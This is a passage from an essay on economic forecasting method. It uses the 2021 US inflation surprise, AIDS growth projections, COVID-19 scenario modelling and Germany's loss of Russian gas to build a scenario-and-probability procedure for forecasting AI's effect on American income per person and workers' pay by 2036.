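American inflation in 2021 is a recent test. Consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9 percent, about twice what most forecasters expected. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) tried to forecast that year's inflation using only data available in December 2020.

| Method | Forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
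| Simple equation fitted to 1960–2020 | 3.5% |
| The same equation fitted to 1973–1980 | 6.2% |
| Average of five machine-learning models using about 128 economic series | 3.0% |
| Equation whose relationships change as data arrive | 1.7% |
| Actual inflation | 6.9% |

The simple equation did badly because most of its data came from decades of low, stable inflation. The equation that adapts did worst because it had just adjusted to the weak price rises of 2020. Statistical tests for a break didn't help either, since they detect breaks in past data and this one had not happened yet. Stevanović's judgement that 2021 would look like the 1970s did help. He based it on supply-chain pressure, recovering oil prices and loose monetary policy.

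He wrote the paper after the outcome was known, although he reports making a similar forecast in May 2021. The method also came within half a point when he applied it to the inflation of 1979. He acknowledges that the method worked because 2021 resembled the 1970s, and that the problem of choosing the right precedent remains unsolved.

The choice is harder for AI, because forecasters who take electricity or the personal computer as their precedent get modest growth, while those who take the industrial revolution get much larger growth. AIDS economists had the same trouble with the Black Death, from which Young drew one lesson and Bloom and Mahal drew the opposite.

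Experienced forecasters can also trust the wrong relationship. DeLong, in *Models Meeting Structural-Economic Mayhem*, recalls that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, expected inflation to stay high unless unemployment rose substantially. Summers relied on a long-standing link between job vacancies and unemployment, which then broke down. DeLong had made the opposite mistake and expected inflation to pass quickly. He concluded that he did not dare give a number for the next year. Finance ministries still have to put numbers in their budgets, though, so forecasters need a responsible way to provide them.

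### A procedure

1. Name the outcome, the place, the date, the baseline and the condition. Epstein's death rates for South Africa, for example, applied only if nobody got treatment.
2. Forecast several outcomes. AIDS had little measurable effect on income per person in countries where it cut life expectancy by more than ten years.
3. List everything the model holds fixed, and write next to each item something that could move it. For AIDS, the list would have included the price of drugs, and competition from generic manufacturers would have been an obvious entry beside it.
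4. Change the assumptions one at a time and note which ones change the sign of the answer. In Young's scenarios, the effect of HIV on births did. Then change them in pairs, because assumptions can interact.
5. Give probabilities to policy responses and large price falls. A forecast that leaves out treatment gives it a probability of zero, whether or not the forecaster meant to.
6. Choose early indicators that would differ between the scenarios, preferably from households, schools and firms. Some African children were missing school because of AIDS by the mid-1990s, decades before the loss of skills could affect GDP.
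7. Record the forecasts, set dates for checking them, and score them. The Census Bureau's projections for Botswana started from too high an HIV prevalence, which household surveys could have exposed within a few years.

Forecasters often skip the last step. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found few lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Most forecasters had not stated how confident they were, and hardly anyone had planned to check their forecasts later.

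### Putting a probability on treatment

As an illustration, suppose an economist in 2000 thinks that by 2015 AIDS will leave a country's output 20 percent below its baseline if treatment stays expensive and 4 percent below if it becomes cheap. The expected loss then depends on how likely treatment is to become cheap.

| Chance of cheap treatment | Calculation | Expected loss of output |
|---|---|---|
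| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% | 12% |

Including a chance of treatment can improve the forecast even if the economist gets the probability wrong. If the true chance is 50 percent, an economist who guesses 20 percent overestimates the expected loss by 4.8 points, while one who leaves treatment out overestimates it by 8 points.

The actual loss won't be 16.8 percent, however, because treatment either becomes cheap or doesn't. A government that budgeted for 16.8 percent would be short of money in one case and would have cut far too much in the other. The economist should therefore publish both losses and their probabilities along with the average.

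The calculation also shows the value of making treatment more likely. A campaign that raised the chance of treatment from 20 to 50 percent would reduce the expected loss by 4.8 percent of output, which donors could compare with the campaign's cost. If donors then pay because of the forecast, the forecast has not failed, since it already included that possibility.

A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Treatment did become cheap, so a forecast of 0 percent scores 1, 20 percent scores 0.64 and 50 percent scores 0.25. The score becomes informative only over many forecasts, because someone who always expects prices to collapse would do well here and badly on most other drugs.

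### Income per person in 2036

The same steps work for AI. A forecaster might ask how much higher American income per person will be in 2036 than it would be if AI stayed as capable and as widely used as it was at the end of 2026. The baseline has to include the AI already in use. Otherwise the forecaster repeats the problem Nattrass found in South Africa, where the no-AIDS trend already included some of the epidemic's effect.

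The forecast should also include the average worker's pay, since it may move differently. The table uses the earlier model, in which AI adds labour and a third of income goes to capital. In the central case, AI does extra work equal to 30 percent of what people do, and capital grows by 15 percent, half of what it would need to keep up with labour. All the inputs are invented.

| Assumption changed | Income per person | Average worker's pay |
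|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | +25% | −4.0% |
| Capital does not grow | +19% | −8.4% |
| Capital keeps up fully | +30% | 0 |
| AI also raises TFP by 5% | +31% | +0.8% |
| Workers are 3% less skilled because firms train fewer beginners | +23% | −6.2% |
| Laws and public resistance limit AI's extra work to 10%, and capital grows by 5% | +8% | −1.5% |
| AI becomes so cheap that its extra work equals everyone's, and capital grows by 50% | +82% | −9.1% |

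None of these assumptions changes the sign of the effect on income per person, but they can change the sign of the effect on pay. Pay falls in the central case, and a rise in TFP of a little over 4 percent would be enough to turn that loss into a gain, so evidence about TFP and about how fast firms can build capital would be particularly valuable. The government could also restore the average worker's income in the central case with transfers of about 2 percent of GDP, but the model doesn't predict whether it would.

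The forecaster then gives each case a probability, say 30 percent for the case with legal limits, 60 percent for the central case and 10 percent for the one with very cheap AI. The expected gain in income per person is about 26 percent, and nearly a third of it comes from that last case. A forecaster who dismissed it as too unlikely to model would get a much lower average. The 10 percent is a guess, but not a wild one, since economists in the 2026 expert survey gave a 14 percent chance that AI would beat people at most work by 2030.

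Forecasters should be able to tell these cases apart from early indicators sooner than from GDP. The price of having AI do a fixed task, such as reviewing a standard contract, would fall fastest in the last case. The hours of work that firms hand to AI would distinguish the central case from the one with legal limits. Spending on data centres and power stations would help show whether capital is keeping up. The best measure of skills would be how well people with three or four years' experience do their jobs without AI.

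### Does the comparison with AIDS hold up?

The procedure is based on a single case, AIDS, and was drawn up in hindsight, when it is easy to put the price of drugs on a list. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) instead recommends starting from a set of comparable past cases, a method called reference class forecasting, but warns that it can miss outcomes without precedent. There is no agreed set for AI, and one epidemic is not enough to make one, so the small effect of AIDS on income per person is no evidence that AI's effect will be small.

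In *COVID-19 and Global Economic Growth*, Trotter, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) cited several of the AIDS growth models but wrote that they did not expect the insights to transfer directly to COVID-19, because the two diseases were so different. AI differs from AIDS even more, since it may add the equivalent of workers where AIDS removed them. AI forecasters should therefore not reuse the AIDS models' estimates or offsetting effects. They can still list what their own model holds fixed and test each item, because that method doesn't depend on the direction of the shock, although the list will be different.

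The COVID-19 pandemic offers a partial check on the procedure. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had four to nine teams at a time project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored 14 rounds of these projections. They separated errors in the scenarios from errors in the models by scoring the models only for weeks in which the scenarios had stayed close to reality. This method would have prevented many arguments about the AIDS projections, because critics often blamed the model when a condition assumed in the projection had not held.

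Even in those weeks, the individual models were badly overconfident. A typical model's 95 percent range contained the actual figure only about 40 percent of the time. Pooling the models in a way that preserved their disagreements raised this to about 80 percent. That is a reason to combine rival models of AI rather than pick one, but not to average them into one figure. Averaging Arndt and Lewis's forecast of a loss with ING Barings' forecast of a similar-sized gain would have given a reassuring number near zero and hidden the uncertainty.

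The loss of Russian gas in 2022 supports the advice on baselines and on reporting several outcomes. Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023) reports that studies funded by German business associations and unions had warned that an embargo would cut GDP by 6 to 12 percent, while a group of economists forecast a fall of 1 to 3 percent. Russia itself cut off the gas in the summer of 2022, and German GDP still grew by 2 percent that year, so the more optimistic forecast appeared clearly right. Firms and households used less gas, and Germany found other suppliers.

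Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, objected that before the invasion of Ukraine, forecasters had expected the German economy to grow strongly. A year after the invasion, output was 4.3 percent lower than they had forecast and real wages were 3.4 percent lower. These figures include every effect of the war, so they overstate the effect of losing Russian gas. But looking only at GDP would miss the largest fall in German real wages since 1950. Krebs also credits luck and government decisions with preventing a worse outcome, so the gloomier forecasts, like those of collapse from AIDS, were never fully tested.

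These cases are not a random sample either, and neither involved a technology that can do people's work. They show only that the steps can help outside the case they came from.

Speed is the most serious objection. An AIDS forecaster had about ten years between infection and death to notice a mistake. The COVID-19 modellers had much less. They spent about five weeks before publication turning scenarios into projections, and new variants that no scenario had allowed for overturned 7 of their 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. AI may also change faster than forecasters can study it. A four-year study of skills could describe people who trained with a kind of AI that nobody uses any more, so slow indicators lose much of their value, and probabilities go out of date quickly.

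Howerton and colleagues describe a partial remedy. After the Omicron variant forced the teams to abandon a round, they included in half of their scenarios an unspecified new variant that could evade immunity. Their later rounds stayed valid to the end. An AI forecaster could similarly reserve one scenario for an unspecified jump in capability, give it a probability, and set a date a few months ahead for rewriting all the scenarios.
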